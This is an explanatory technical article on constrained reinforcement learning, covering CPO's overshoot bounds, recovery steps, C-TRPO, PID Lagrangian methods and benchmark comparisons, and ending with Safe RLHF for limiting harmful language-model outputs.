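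These results explain why CPO can do much better than its own bound, but they do not give a designer a number to rely on. Calculating the coefficients requires the environment's transition probabilities, and Zhang and Ross call the calculation impractical for large problems.

They also help least when mistakes are permanent. Suppose two policies differ only in their first choice, which commits the agent permanently to one of two separate sets of states. The original lemma is then exact, because the trajectories never rejoin. An agent that deletes a database or breaks its own arm is closer to this case than to the robot that takes a wrong turn, so a designer worried about irreversible harm has less reason to dismiss the bound as too pessimistic.

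### What the bound leaves out

The theorem assumes exact values for the cost advantages, the KL divergence and the old policy's expected cost. In practice, CPO estimates all three. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, which extends the bound to limits on the probability of a high total cost, notes that neither its own guarantees nor CPO's account for errors in the estimated advantages and expected costs.

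Some of these errors are easy to include in the bound. Underestimating the old policy's expected cost increases the possible overshoot by the same amount. Achiam derives a correction to the reward bound for errors in the estimated advantages, and the same steps work for cost. If every estimated cost advantage is within e of its true value, and the estimates average to zero under the old policy, the new policy can exceed the limit by up to an additional √(2δ)e/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, this is about 28e. An error of 0.1 would add 2.8, more than half of the limit of 5 in the Point-Circle experiment.

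The theorem also doesn't cover recovery steps. The derivation still holds with the surrogate's prediction in place of d, so after a recovery step the true cost is at most the predicted cost plus the step-size term. But the predicted cost may be well above the limit.

*ProSh* (2025), which proposes restricting the agent's actions directly, criticises trust-region methods because they cannot formally guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. This is a fair reading of the theorem, because CPO's linear problem normally pushes each step to the edge of the trust region throughout training, so the step-size term does not shrink unless the designer reduces δ. This does not settle whether overshoots add up over many updates.

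Milosevic and colleagues try to remove the overshoot by modifying the divergence that the trust region uses to measure distance. Every trust region then contains only policies that meet the limit, so in this idealised form no update can break it, whatever the value of δ. The practical version again relies on approximations and an estimate of expected cost, so it can still exceed the limit, but they report competitive rewards and smaller violations than with common safe algorithms.

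## Does training stay within the limit from one update to the next?

Achiam and colleagues derive a theoretical CPO update that never breaks the limit if the first policy meets it, but its steps are usually too small to be useful. The practical version can exceed the limit at every update, but these overshoots do not add up as long as a step with a predicted cost at or below d is available each time.

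### An update that never breaks the limit

The theoretical update adds an allowance for error to the predicted cost. If K is the average KL divergence between the new policy and the old one, the new policy must satisfy

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + κ√K ≤ d

where κ = √2 × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)². The allowance κ√K is the most by which the surrogate can underestimate the new policy's cost, so any policy that passes this test also meets the real limit. A similar allowance on the reward stops an update from lowering it.

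If the old policy is feasible, at least one policy passes, because both added terms are zero when the policy stays the same. So if training starts with a feasible policy, every later policy is feasible too.

The drawback is that a large κ allows only short steps. In the earlier example with two weights, g = (3, 4), b = (0, 1), H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.02. When the policy is 0.1 under its limit, the practical update takes a step of length 0.2, with a predicted reward gain of 0.92. With κ = 5, the best step that passes the theoretical test has length 0.024 and a predicted gain of 0.12. A realistic κ is far larger, about 5,600 for γ = 0.995 and ε_C = 0.1.

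A fixed κ can stop training. In the example, a step with divergence K can cut the predicted cost by at most 1.41√K. If the policy is exactly at the limit and κ is above 1.41, every step fails the test, however small. The correct κ would shrink with the step, because ε_C depends on the new policy, but nobody knows ε_C in advance.

### Why overshoots do not add up

The practical update drops the allowance and caps the divergence at δ instead. If some step in the trust region has a predicted cost of at most d, the new policy's true cost is at most d plus the step-size term. The old policy's cost doesn't appear in this bound because CPO already counts any existing overshoot in c, the gap that the next step has to close.

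Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the expected cost after each update is 0.02 higher than predicted. The first update is predicted to reach the limit, but it brings the cost to 0.12. The second is predicted to lower the cost by 0.02, but the same error cancels the reduction, so the cost stays at 0.12 instead of rising to 0.14. The overshoot is still 0.02 after a hundred updates, so it is bounded, but the policy has been over the limit after every update.

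### When no allowed step reaches the limit

The bound assumes that CPO's update problem has a solution. The largest predicted cut within the trust region is √(2δs), where s = bᵀH⁻¹b, so there is no solution when

c > 0 and c²/s > 2δ

CPO then takes a recovery step, which uses the whole trust region to lower cost:

x = −√(2δ/s) × H⁻¹b

In the two-weight example, s = 1 and 2δ = 0.04. If the policy is 0.25 over its limit, c²/s is 0.0625, which is more than 2δ, so no allowed step reaches the limit. The recovery step is (0, −0.2), which leaves a predicted gap of 0.05 and lowers the predicted reward by 0.8. If the gradients stay the same, the next update can close the gap with an ordinary step of (0.194, −0.05), which raises the predicted reward by 0.38. A policy that was 0.9 over the limit would need four recovery steps before an ordinary one.

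Achiam and colleagues justify the direction of the recovery step by showing that ordinary steps approach that direction as the limit becomes unreachable. For example, at a gap of 0.19, the ordinary step is (0.062, −0.19).

In the worst case, each recovery step raises the true cost by the step-size term minus the predicted cut, so several bad steps in a row could take the policy further and further from the limit.

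Smaller steps make this less likely, because they shrink the surrogate's error faster than they shrink the amount by which the next update can reduce the expected cost. With small enough steps, a single update should therefore be able to undo the previous update's overshoot.

The exception is a policy whose cost barely responds to small changes, which makes s close to zero. Suppose an assistant answers a single prompt and δ is 0.02. One update can reduce the share of harmful answers from 50% to about 40%, but from 99% to only about 96.5%.

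### Bad starts, impossible limits and noisy estimates

If the policy starts over the limit, the argument for the theoretical update fails at the first step. The practical update can use recovery steps to lower the policy's cost, but the agent keeps violating the limit until they succeed.

If no policy can meet the limit, CPO may keep taking recovery steps, which ignore reward, until training ends. The same can happen when a feasible policy exists but small cost-cutting steps don't lead to it. In both cases the cost levels off above the limit, so the designer can't tell from the training curve whether the limit is impossible to meet or the search is stuck. Training several policies to minimize cost alone, from different starting points, would give some idea of how low the cost can go.

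Sampling error is a problem even with a sensible limit and a good starting policy. If the expected cost of the policy in the earlier three-prompt example is 0.01 over the limit, the average cost in a sample of 100 conversations will still be at or under the limit about 42% of the time. With 10,000 conversations, this happens about 2% of the time. When it does, CPO's update isn't required to lower the cost and may raise it.

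Milosevic and colleagues say that in practice CPO tends to oscillate around the limit with large overshoots. They attribute this to noisy estimates of the cost advantage and to the constraint having no effect on an update until the policy is close to the limit. The step-size term remains even if every estimate is exact, so their claim that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction with unlimited samples is too strong.

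Cost estimates that are consistently too low are worse than random noise because a bigger sample doesn't fix them. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses this by adding an intrinsic cost to the environment's own cost. Its version of CPO also starts lowering cost as soon as the policy exceeds the limit, whereas the original ignores reward only when a single update can't bring the policy back within the limit.

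Errors in the linear forecast are less worrying, because the line search usually catches them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that methods with a learned multiplier do not replace a hard safety filter, and that physical systems often need further safeguards during training and deployment. The same advice seems right for CPO.

### Leaving a margin

The simplest remedy is to train with a lower limit than the real one. If every update overshoots by 0.02, a training limit of 0.08 keeps the true cost at 0.10. This lowers the expected reward by roughly the margin between the two limits times the multiplier. In the two-answer example, where the multiplier is 0.6, a margin of 0.02 reduces the expected reward from 0.46 to 0.448. A designer can base the margin on overshoots in earlier runs, although a later run may overshoot by more.

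Achiam and colleagues instead use *cost shaping*, which adds Δ, a small network's prediction of the probability of danger, to each step's cost. Because Δ is never negative, any policy that meets the limit on the shaped cost also meets it on the true cost.

Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of spending one step in an unsafe region, and the network correctly predicts this at each of the five steps before. The true expected cost is 0.1 and the five predictions add 0.5, so the shaped cost is 0.6. If the limit on the shaped cost is 0.6, the true cost stays at 0.1. Halving the chance of entering the region would halve both the true cost and the added cost, so this margin shrinks as the risk falls, unlike a fixed one.

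Cost shaping also gives the robot a signal before it does anything unsafe, which helps when violations are rare. But the network can only learn about dangers that appear in its data. CPO retrains the network at every iteration, so the shaped cost of a policy can change even if the policy doesn't.

Achiam and colleagues trained CPO with and without cost shaping and compared the true costs. They found that shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, but that CPO nearly met the limit without it. They present the comparison as learning curves and don't report how often or by how much each version exceeded the limit. They used a weight of 1 on Δ in most tasks but only 0.01 in Ant-Gather, where even twenty steps of warning would add at most about a fifth to the cost of a violation.

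### Trust regions with only safe policies

CPO lets a step run right up to the limit, where a small error is enough to cause a violation. Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), which Milosevic and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, makes steps towards the limit count as longer. It measures the distance between two policies as

average KL divergence + β × barrier

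The barrier depends on how far below the limit each policy is. In the idealised version, it grows to infinity as the new policy approaches the limit, so every trust region contains only feasible policies.

Nobody can compute this barrier exactly, because it depends on the new policy's true cost. The practical algorithm uses the surrogate cost instead, and then approximates the whole distance with a quadratic, as CPO does for KL divergence. If m is the current policy's room under the limit, the barrier in the experiments has the effect of replacing the matrix H with

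H + (β/m) × bbᵀ

As m shrinks, the second term grows, and C-TRPO turns its steps away from directions that raise cost. The table applies this to the two-weight example with β = 1.

| Room under the limit | CPO: rise in cost | C-TRPO: rise in cost | CPO: reward gain | C-TRPO: reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.097 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

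In the last two rows, CPO uses all the remaining room under the limit, while C-TRPO uses about a quarter of it. *CSPO* describes updates like C-TRPO's as conservative but stable near the limit.

The quadratic still allows some violations. If reward depended only on the second weight, the proposed step from a policy 0.01 below the limit would raise cost by 0.02. The line search rejects this step because the practical barrier is infinite beyond the limit. But the barrier used in the experiments is only m at the limit, so the search can still accept a step that brings cost almost to the limit.

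C-TRPO's worst-case bound on cost has the same form as CPO's, but δ shrinks by the part of the distance that comes from the barrier. For the step in the middle row, this makes the step-size term only about 7% smaller. The unused room of 0.078 below the limit probably protects more, because it can absorb an overshoot.

Milosevic and colleagues also prove that a safe policy stays safe and converges to the best safe one if the steps are infinitely small and the gradients are exact. The proof assumes that the network can represent every policy.

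Real updates can still break the limit, so C-TRPO also needs recovery steps. These begin as soon as the policy is over the limit and continue until its expected cost falls to 80% of the limit. At a limit of 10, for example, a policy that reaches 10.5 must come down to 8 before training optimizes reward again. Without this rule, policies that started out unsafe could get stuck at the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms, including CPO, on eight simulated robot tasks. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds per task. The researchers measured safety during training by *cost regret*, which adds up the amounts by which successive policies exceed the limit. If the limit is 10 and three policies have expected costs of 12, 7 and 11, the cost regret is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, because a policy below the limit does not offset those above it.

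Averaged across the tasks, C-TRPO's final policies met the limit and CPO's did not. C-TRPO earned about as much reward as the leading algorithms and had notably lower cost regret than the other high-reward algorithms. P3O had even lower cost regret, but its cost stayed well below the limit and it earned less reward.

The recovery rule alone doesn't explain C-TRPO's advantage over CPO. Adding the same rule to CPO made CPO safer, but C-TRPO had lower cost regret even without the rule. C-TRPO depends on good cost estimates. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost predictions in one task, cost regret rose with the amount of noise.

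C-TRPO is also hard to scale to large networks. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) propose a simpler algorithm based on PPO. It penalises an update only if the predicted rise in cost exceeds a set fraction of the gap between the policy's current cost and the limit. With a fraction of one half, a policy whose cost is 0.10 below the limit could raise it by 0.05 in one update and 0.025 in the next without a penalty. The algorithm has no separate recovery step and can allow unsafe policies during training. The researchers think this is often acceptable when fine-tuning language models, where only the final policy has to be safe.

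### Keeping exploratory policies safe in RLHF

By contrast, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that produces responses during training to meet the limits, including policies used only to gather data, because people may evaluate, inspect or even deploy a language model while it is still in training.

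Those extra policies matter because the method has no reward model. It determines each weight update by making small random changes to the weights and using people's comparisons of the responses before and after. One of these altered copies can exceed the limit even when the original policy is safely under it.

The method maximises

J(π) + η × Σ log(mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the room under limit i and η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the room disappears, which pushes the policy away from the limit. Each update has three stages:

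- People judge whether responses from the current policy are harmless enough. The algorithm estimates the room from their answers and subtracts an allowance for sampling error.
- People compare responses from the current policy with responses from the altered copies. Each pair uses the same random seed, so the responses differ only if the change in the weights makes a difference.
- The algorithm chooses a step short enough that no limit loses more than half of its remaining room.

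Repeated halving would eventually leave almost no room under the limit, so the proof also relies on the logarithm to push the policy away from the limit. Chen and colleagues show that, with high probability, the room stays at or above a fixed positive amount for the main policies, and at or above half that amount for the altered copies.

This guarantee has demanding assumptions. The designer must start with a policy that is known to meet every limit, and know how sharply reward and cost can change with the weights. People's judgements must follow a known probability model. When the policy is near one or more limits, some change to the weights must move it away from all of them at once, which rules out limits that conflict there.

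The guaranteed room is also tiny. With η = 0.05, the formula gives at most 0.004 for one limit and 0.0000005 for three. Once the target error is small enough, halving the error in the final reward takes about 256 times as many human judgements.

Chen and colleagues tested the method against a primal-dual method on an artificial problem with six states and three limits, and on the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They kept the language model's original weights fixed and trained only eight added parameters. Programs simulated the human judgements in both tests.

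| Test | Measure | Safe-exploration method | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem, low noise | Main policies over a limit | 0% | 66.6% |
| | Share of possible reward gain | 60% | 94% |
| Artificial problem, high noise | Main policies over a limit | 0% | 68.9% |
| | Share of possible reward gain | 35% | 87% |
| Language model | Main policies over the limit | 0% | 43.5% |
| | Final helpfulness, from 2.39 | 2.74 | 2.94 |

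On the artificial problem, where exact costs were available, every altered copy also met the limits. The language-model result is less certain. The smallest estimated room below the limit for any main policy was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so that policy could have been slightly over. For the altered copies, Chen and colleagues report only the average room at each update, so some individual copies could also have been over the limit.

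The tests also used more practical settings than the proof allows. With three limits, the proof would require random changes to the weights to be smaller than one millionth, but the changes in the artificial problem were at least 0.05. The experiments are therefore evidence that the general approach works, but they don't show that the formal guarantee held.

The method that was safer during training produced less helpful policies. Even counting only its feasible policies, the primal-dual method reached an average helpfulness of 2.86, compared with 2.74 for the safer method. A designer who can tolerate violations during training could keep one of those feasible policies and have a more helpful model.

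## How does CPO compare with learned penalties in control experiments?

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether CPO controls cost better than a learned penalty. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept simulated robots closer to their cost limits. In 2019, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found the opposite on a larger and harder set of tasks. In results from 2026, the two methods perform much more similarly, and which does better depends on the task and probably on how each method was tuned.

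### How a learned penalty overshoots

A primal-dual method keeps one multiplier λ throughout training and adjusts it after every batch of data:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + α(J_C(π_k) − d))

Here α is a learning rate. The multiplier λ rises while expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never drops below zero. Each update also adjusts the policy slightly to increase the total of r − λc.

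The earlier assistant chooses between a risky answer (reward 1, cost 1) and a safe one (reward 0.4, cost 0), with a cost limit of 0.1. The right value for the multiplier λ is 0.6. At every update, the method measures the cost, adjusts λ and then changes the policy. In this example, α = 1 and each update changes the share of risky answers by 0.2 × (0.6 − λ).

| Update | Share of risky answers | Multiplier after adjustment |
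|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 32% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 37% | 0.65 |
| 6 | 36% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0% | 1.08 |
| 15 | 0% | 0.58 |

The assistant exceeds the limit at update 2, but the share of risky answers keeps rising until update 5 because the multiplier doesn't pass 0.6 until then. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, and reaches twice its correct value. The assistant then gives no risky answers from update 10 to update 15, while the multiplier falls. A second overshoot peaks at 20% around update 22.

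CPO would stop the first step at about 10%, because it calculates a new multiplier for each step and its surrogate is exact when there is only one prompt.

### PID control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the plain rule is what engineers call *integral control*. The multiplier is a running total of past differences between cost and limit, so it is slow to build up and slow to fall. They add two terms from the standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

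λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

Δ is the current difference J_C − d, and I is the running total of these differences, with the total kept at or above zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. The designer chooses the three constants. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the plain rule.

The proportional term responds to a violation at once and stops responding when the violation ends. With K_P = 4 and K_I = 1 in the example above, the multiplier passes 0.6 at update 3 instead of update 5. The share of risky answers peaks at 22% and falls steadily to 12% by update 10 and 10% by update 15, with no second overshoot. The derivative term can act earlier, because it responds to rising cost before the policy reaches the limit.

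Stooke and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots, including a four-legged one that had to reach a series of goals with a cost limit of 50. With the plain rule, a higher K_I reduced the oscillations in cost but eventually also reduced the reward, apparently because the multiplier swung between extremes. With a proportional term, most oscillations disappeared for K_I above 0.0001 and rewards stayed fairly high up to about 0.1, so a wide range of values worked. In another task, a derivative term removed the overshoot.

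The right multiplier, like the right fixed penalty, grows with the scale of the reward, and the constants used to learn it have to grow by the same factor to produce the same training run. Stooke and colleagues fix this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. CPO avoids the problem because its multiplier ν grows in proportion to the reward gradient, which leaves its step unchanged.

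Their main experiments compare PID control with the plain rule, not with CPO. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different method for keeping costs within a budget, reports no significant difference between PID control and a plain learned penalty, even after a lot of tuning. In one car task, average costs during training were 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with the plain rule, 16.8 with CPO and 19.9 with no constraint. Task rewards were almost identical, so none of the three methods changed the car's behaviour much.

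### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated agents: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. All three did the circle-running task described earlier. The point mass and the ant also did the Gather tasks, in which they collected apples while avoiding bombs.

| Task | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 5 |
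| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 10 |

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust region, line search and batch sizes, so the main difference was how each method chose its multiplier. The paper also tested TRPO without constraints, and the resulting policies broke the limits, which shows that the limits were not trivial to meet.

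CPO brought cost almost exactly to the limit in the two point-mass tasks and close to it in the others. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but often overshot or over-corrected on the way. In Ant-Circle, the primal-dual method roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The multiplier then rose too slowly to prevent a large spike in cost.

Starting with a high multiplier might avoid such spikes. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in the point-mass tasks, the agent stayed within the limit but could lose a substantial amount of reward. The multiplier's learning rate of 0.01 helps explain this loss. In Point-Circle, even an agent with zero cost is only 5 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by at most 0.05 per update and needs at least 20,000 updates to reach zero. In Point-Gather, it would need a million. A more moderate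 starting value might have done better.

The multiplier's learning rate also raises doubts about the main comparison. The researchers tried only 0.001 and 0.01, and the higher value worked better, so an even higher one might have done better still. At 0.01, if an agent exceeds the limit by one bomb per episode, the penalty per bomb takes 100 updates to rise by 1, while each apple is worth 10. The spike in Ant-Circle is evidence of lag, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it a better-tuned multiplier would have removed.

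Most of the cost curves also show the shaped cost instead of the true cost. Point-Gather is the exception because its episodes are short. Plotting the shaped cost makes sense because the algorithms were constraining it. But the shaped cost can exceed the limit when the true cost doesn't, so the curves may exaggerate violations by both methods.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built a harder test called Safety Gym. It has three robots: Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo. Each has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. Each combination of robot and task has two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

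Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and ran each method with three seeds. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

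| Method | Final reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The two Lagrangian methods, which use learned penalties, nearly met the limit, while CPO removed only about half of TRPO's excess cost. CPO earned more reward, but Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it. CPO also did worse during training, with more than twice the cost rate of the Lagrangian methods. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, calls this result surprising and says it overturned an earlier finding.

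CPO exceeded the cost limit most with Doggo, where its excess cost was 1.07, compared with 0.35 for Point and 0.36 for Car. The Lagrangian methods kept Doggo close to the limit, but their rewards were only 0.00 and 0.05, so Doggo had learned almost nothing useful.

Ray and colleagues think approximation errors stopped CPO from meeting the limits, and infer that their environments are harder than those in the 2017 paper. They left out the cost shaping that had made CPO more cautious in 2017. Leaving it out is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because CPO had nearly met the limits without it in the earlier tasks. Ray and colleagues also tuned each type of method by hand and warn that the results may not show any method at its best.

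Approximation errors alone don't explain why CPO did worse than the Lagrangian methods, which also rely on estimates. A plausible reason is that CPO's multiplier doesn't carry over from one update to the next. If CPO's cost predictions are always too low by the same amount, the overshoot persists, as in the earlier example. A learned multiplier would keep rising until the measured cost came down to the limit. Stooke and colleagues say the integral term is needed to remove such persistent violations. Neither paper tested whether this accounts for CPO's results. If it does, a designer could get a similar effect in CPO by lowering its training limit a little after each violation.

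### Projections and first-order updates

Later researchers modified CPO in ways that change how it trades reward against cost or how much computation it needs.

Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) first takes the best step for reward, as TRPO would, and then moves to the nearest point that meets the predicted cost limit. In the earlier example with two weights, where the policy is 0.1 below its limit, the reward step is (0.12, 0.16). This would raise cost by 0.16, so PCPO moves back to (0.12, 0.10). The predicted reward gain is 0.76, compared with 0.92 for CPO's step of (0.173, 0.10), because PCPO doesn't use the room left in the trust region after the correction. But PCPO needs no separate recovery step. If the policy is 0.3 over its limit, PCPO moves to (0.12, −0.30), although this lies outside the trust region.

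First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) avoids the matrix H. It first computes the best nearby policy, assuming any set of action probabilities is possible. This policy multiplies each action's current probability by an exponential factor, larger for actions with a high reward advantage and smaller for those with a high cost advantage. FOCOPS then trains the network towards this target with ordinary gradients. It weights cost by a learned multiplier, as primal-dual methods do, instead of solving for new multipliers at each update as CPO does.

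### Recent comparisons

*CSPO* (2026) compares twelve methods, including all of these, on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer collection similar to Safety Gym. In five tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs costs for going too fast. In the other four, it has to navigate around hazards. Every task has a cost limit of 25, and every method trained for 10 million steps with five seeds.

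The paper's own method, also called CSPO, is a primal-dual method with an extra penalty that applies only when the policy is over its limit. The effective multiplier is

λ + a × (J_C − d) / ‖b‖²

where a is a constant between 0 and 1 and ‖b‖ is the length of the cost gradient. This resembles the proportional term in PID control, except that its strength varies. When changes to the weights have little effect on cost, the extra penalty is large. When they have a strong effect, it is small, which makes the policy less likely to overshoot in the other direction.

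The table gives final reward and cost on seven of the tasks.

| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 / 18.3 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper | 1,639 / 28.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| CarButton | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.52 / 25.8 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 0.70 / 23.4 |
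| CarGoal | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 7.0 / 25.0 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 / 26.9 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

CPO met the limit on three of these tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on four. CPO's worst result was 33% over the limit, compared with 7% for PPO-Lagrangian. The learned penalty still controls cost better overall, but by a much smaller margin than in 2019. On Hopper, CPO earned far more reward than PPO-Lagrangian but went 12% over the limit.

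The two variants of CPO had mixed results. On Ant, PCPO kept cost at 18.5 but earned only 1,729, a little over half of CPO's reward. FOCOPS earned 2,871 at a cost of 20.3 on HalfCheetah, another running task, but on PointGoal and CarGoal it ended with costs of about 31 and less reward than CPO. CSPO earned only 2,008 on HalfCheetah, so its good results in the table don't extend to every task.

This ranking is limited evidence because the researchers were testing their own method. They chose one value of a for the running tasks and another for the navigation tasks, while the competing methods mostly used the same settings throughout. All the competing methods came from OmniSafe, whose version of CPO appears to contain the sign and scaling errors described earlier. If so, the results may understate how well CPO can perform.

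The PID results suggest that settings matter a lot. Stooke and colleagues chose their constants by hand and reported high rewards at relatively low cost on Safety Gym. In the 2026 comparison, the PID method did well on Ant, Humanoid and Hopper but earned less than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's reward on PointGoal and CarGoal. Constants that suited the running tasks may have been wrong for navigation.

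The other recent results described earlier are also mixed. CPO's final policies exceeded the cost limit on average in Milosevic and colleagues' robot tasks, but CPO outscored PPO-Lagrangian in MoralityGym, possibly because PPO-Lagrangian's learned multiplier started so low.

### Final cost and cost during training

Two methods can have the same cost rate, or average cost during training, and very different records of violations. If the limit is 25, a policy that costs 25 in every episode has the same cost rate as one that alternates between 0 and 50, but the second breaks the limit in half its episodes. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but prefer the cost rate because it counts every unsafe step. Stooke and colleagues instead add up the amounts by which costs exceed the limit, like the cost regret in the C-TRPO experiments. This total would grow by 25 every second episode for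 the alternating policy and stay at zero for the steady one.

The cost rate therefore suits a designer who cares about total harm, but one who has promised never to exceed a certain level would do better with the sum of excesses. A learned penalty that overshoots and then over-corrects looks better on the cost rate, because its very safe periods offset its violations. CPO clearly had the higher cost rate in Safety Gym, but that doesn't show which method exceeded the limit more often.

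The final costs in *CSPO* are even less informative about spikes, because they cover only the last fifth of training and are interquartile means, which drop the highest and lowest quarters of the values. *CSPO* also reports how many epochs (batches of 20,000 steps) a method needs to get back under the limit after a violation. On Ant, this took 14.0 epochs for PPO-Lagrangian, 8.9 with PID control and 5.2 for CSPO. PID control was faster than the plain rule on seven of the nine tasks, which supports the claim that it reduces lag, even where it earned little reward. The full table of recovery times leaves out CPO, so it can't show whether calculating a new multiplier at every update gives the fast recovery that Achiam and colleagues saw in 2017.

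None of these measures includes violations committed during tuning. If a designer tries five learning rates on a physical robot, the robot commits violations in all five runs, but benchmark results usually cover only the best settings. Counting the other runs would favour CPO, which has no multiplier learning rate to choose. CPO still needs some tuning, though. Achiam and colleagues tried three settings for estimating cost advantages before choosing one.

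## How is an expected-cost limit imposed on a language model?

Researchers usually impose the limit by penalizing cost. One network scores how helpful a response is, another scores how harmful it is, and the language model trains on the first score minus λ times the second. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the multiplier λ and how they update the model's weights. They address the problem CPO was designed to solve, but the main ones, from Safe RLHF in 2023 to Constrained GRPO in 2026, don't use CPO's update.

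### Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose the better of two responses. This choice is confusing when the prompt asks how to become a serial killer and one response is thorough while the other is a refusal. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and a safe response had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violations, self-harm and financial crime. They then ranked responses to the same prompt once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

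The reward model is trained on the helpfulness rankings, under the assumption that a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If A scores 2 points higher, for example, the probability is 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it.

Training compares the average cost with a limit, so the cost needs a fixed zero, which the safe and unsafe labels provide. The cost model's training includes an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. The model learns to give unsafe responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs. The logistic function σ(cost) gives the estimated probability that an annotator would call the response unsafe, which is 88% at a cost of 2 and 5% at a cost of −3.

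The harmlessness rankings are still useful because they show which of two unsafe responses is worse. When Dai and colleagues instead used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

PPO then fine-tunes the language model, while a primal-dual rule adjusts the multiplier:

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α × λ_k × (J_C − d)

The algorithm here estimates J_C with a moving average of recent costs. With α = 0.04, λ = 1 and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises λ by about 8%. At λ = 0.01, the same excess raises it by less than 0.1%, so a multiplier that has fallen close to zero recovers slowly.

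The researchers ran the process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round, they gathered prompts, had annotators judge the current model's responses, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model. From the second round on, they added prompts they had written to attack the model.

| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting multiplier | Cost model's accuracy on safe/unsafe labels |
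|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 85.9% |

A limit of −3 is hard to interpret. It applies to the average cost, not the average probability that a response is unsafe, so it does not limit unsafe responses to 5%. If half the responses had a cost of −8 and half had a cost of 2, the average would be −3, but the model would class half of them as unsafe.

On the evaluation prompts, many of them designed to provoke harmful answers, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human ratings of helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points and ratings of harmlessness by 238. On the usual Elo scale, this means that people would prefer the final model's response to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. However, Alpaca-7B's high rate of harmful responses made it easy to improve on.

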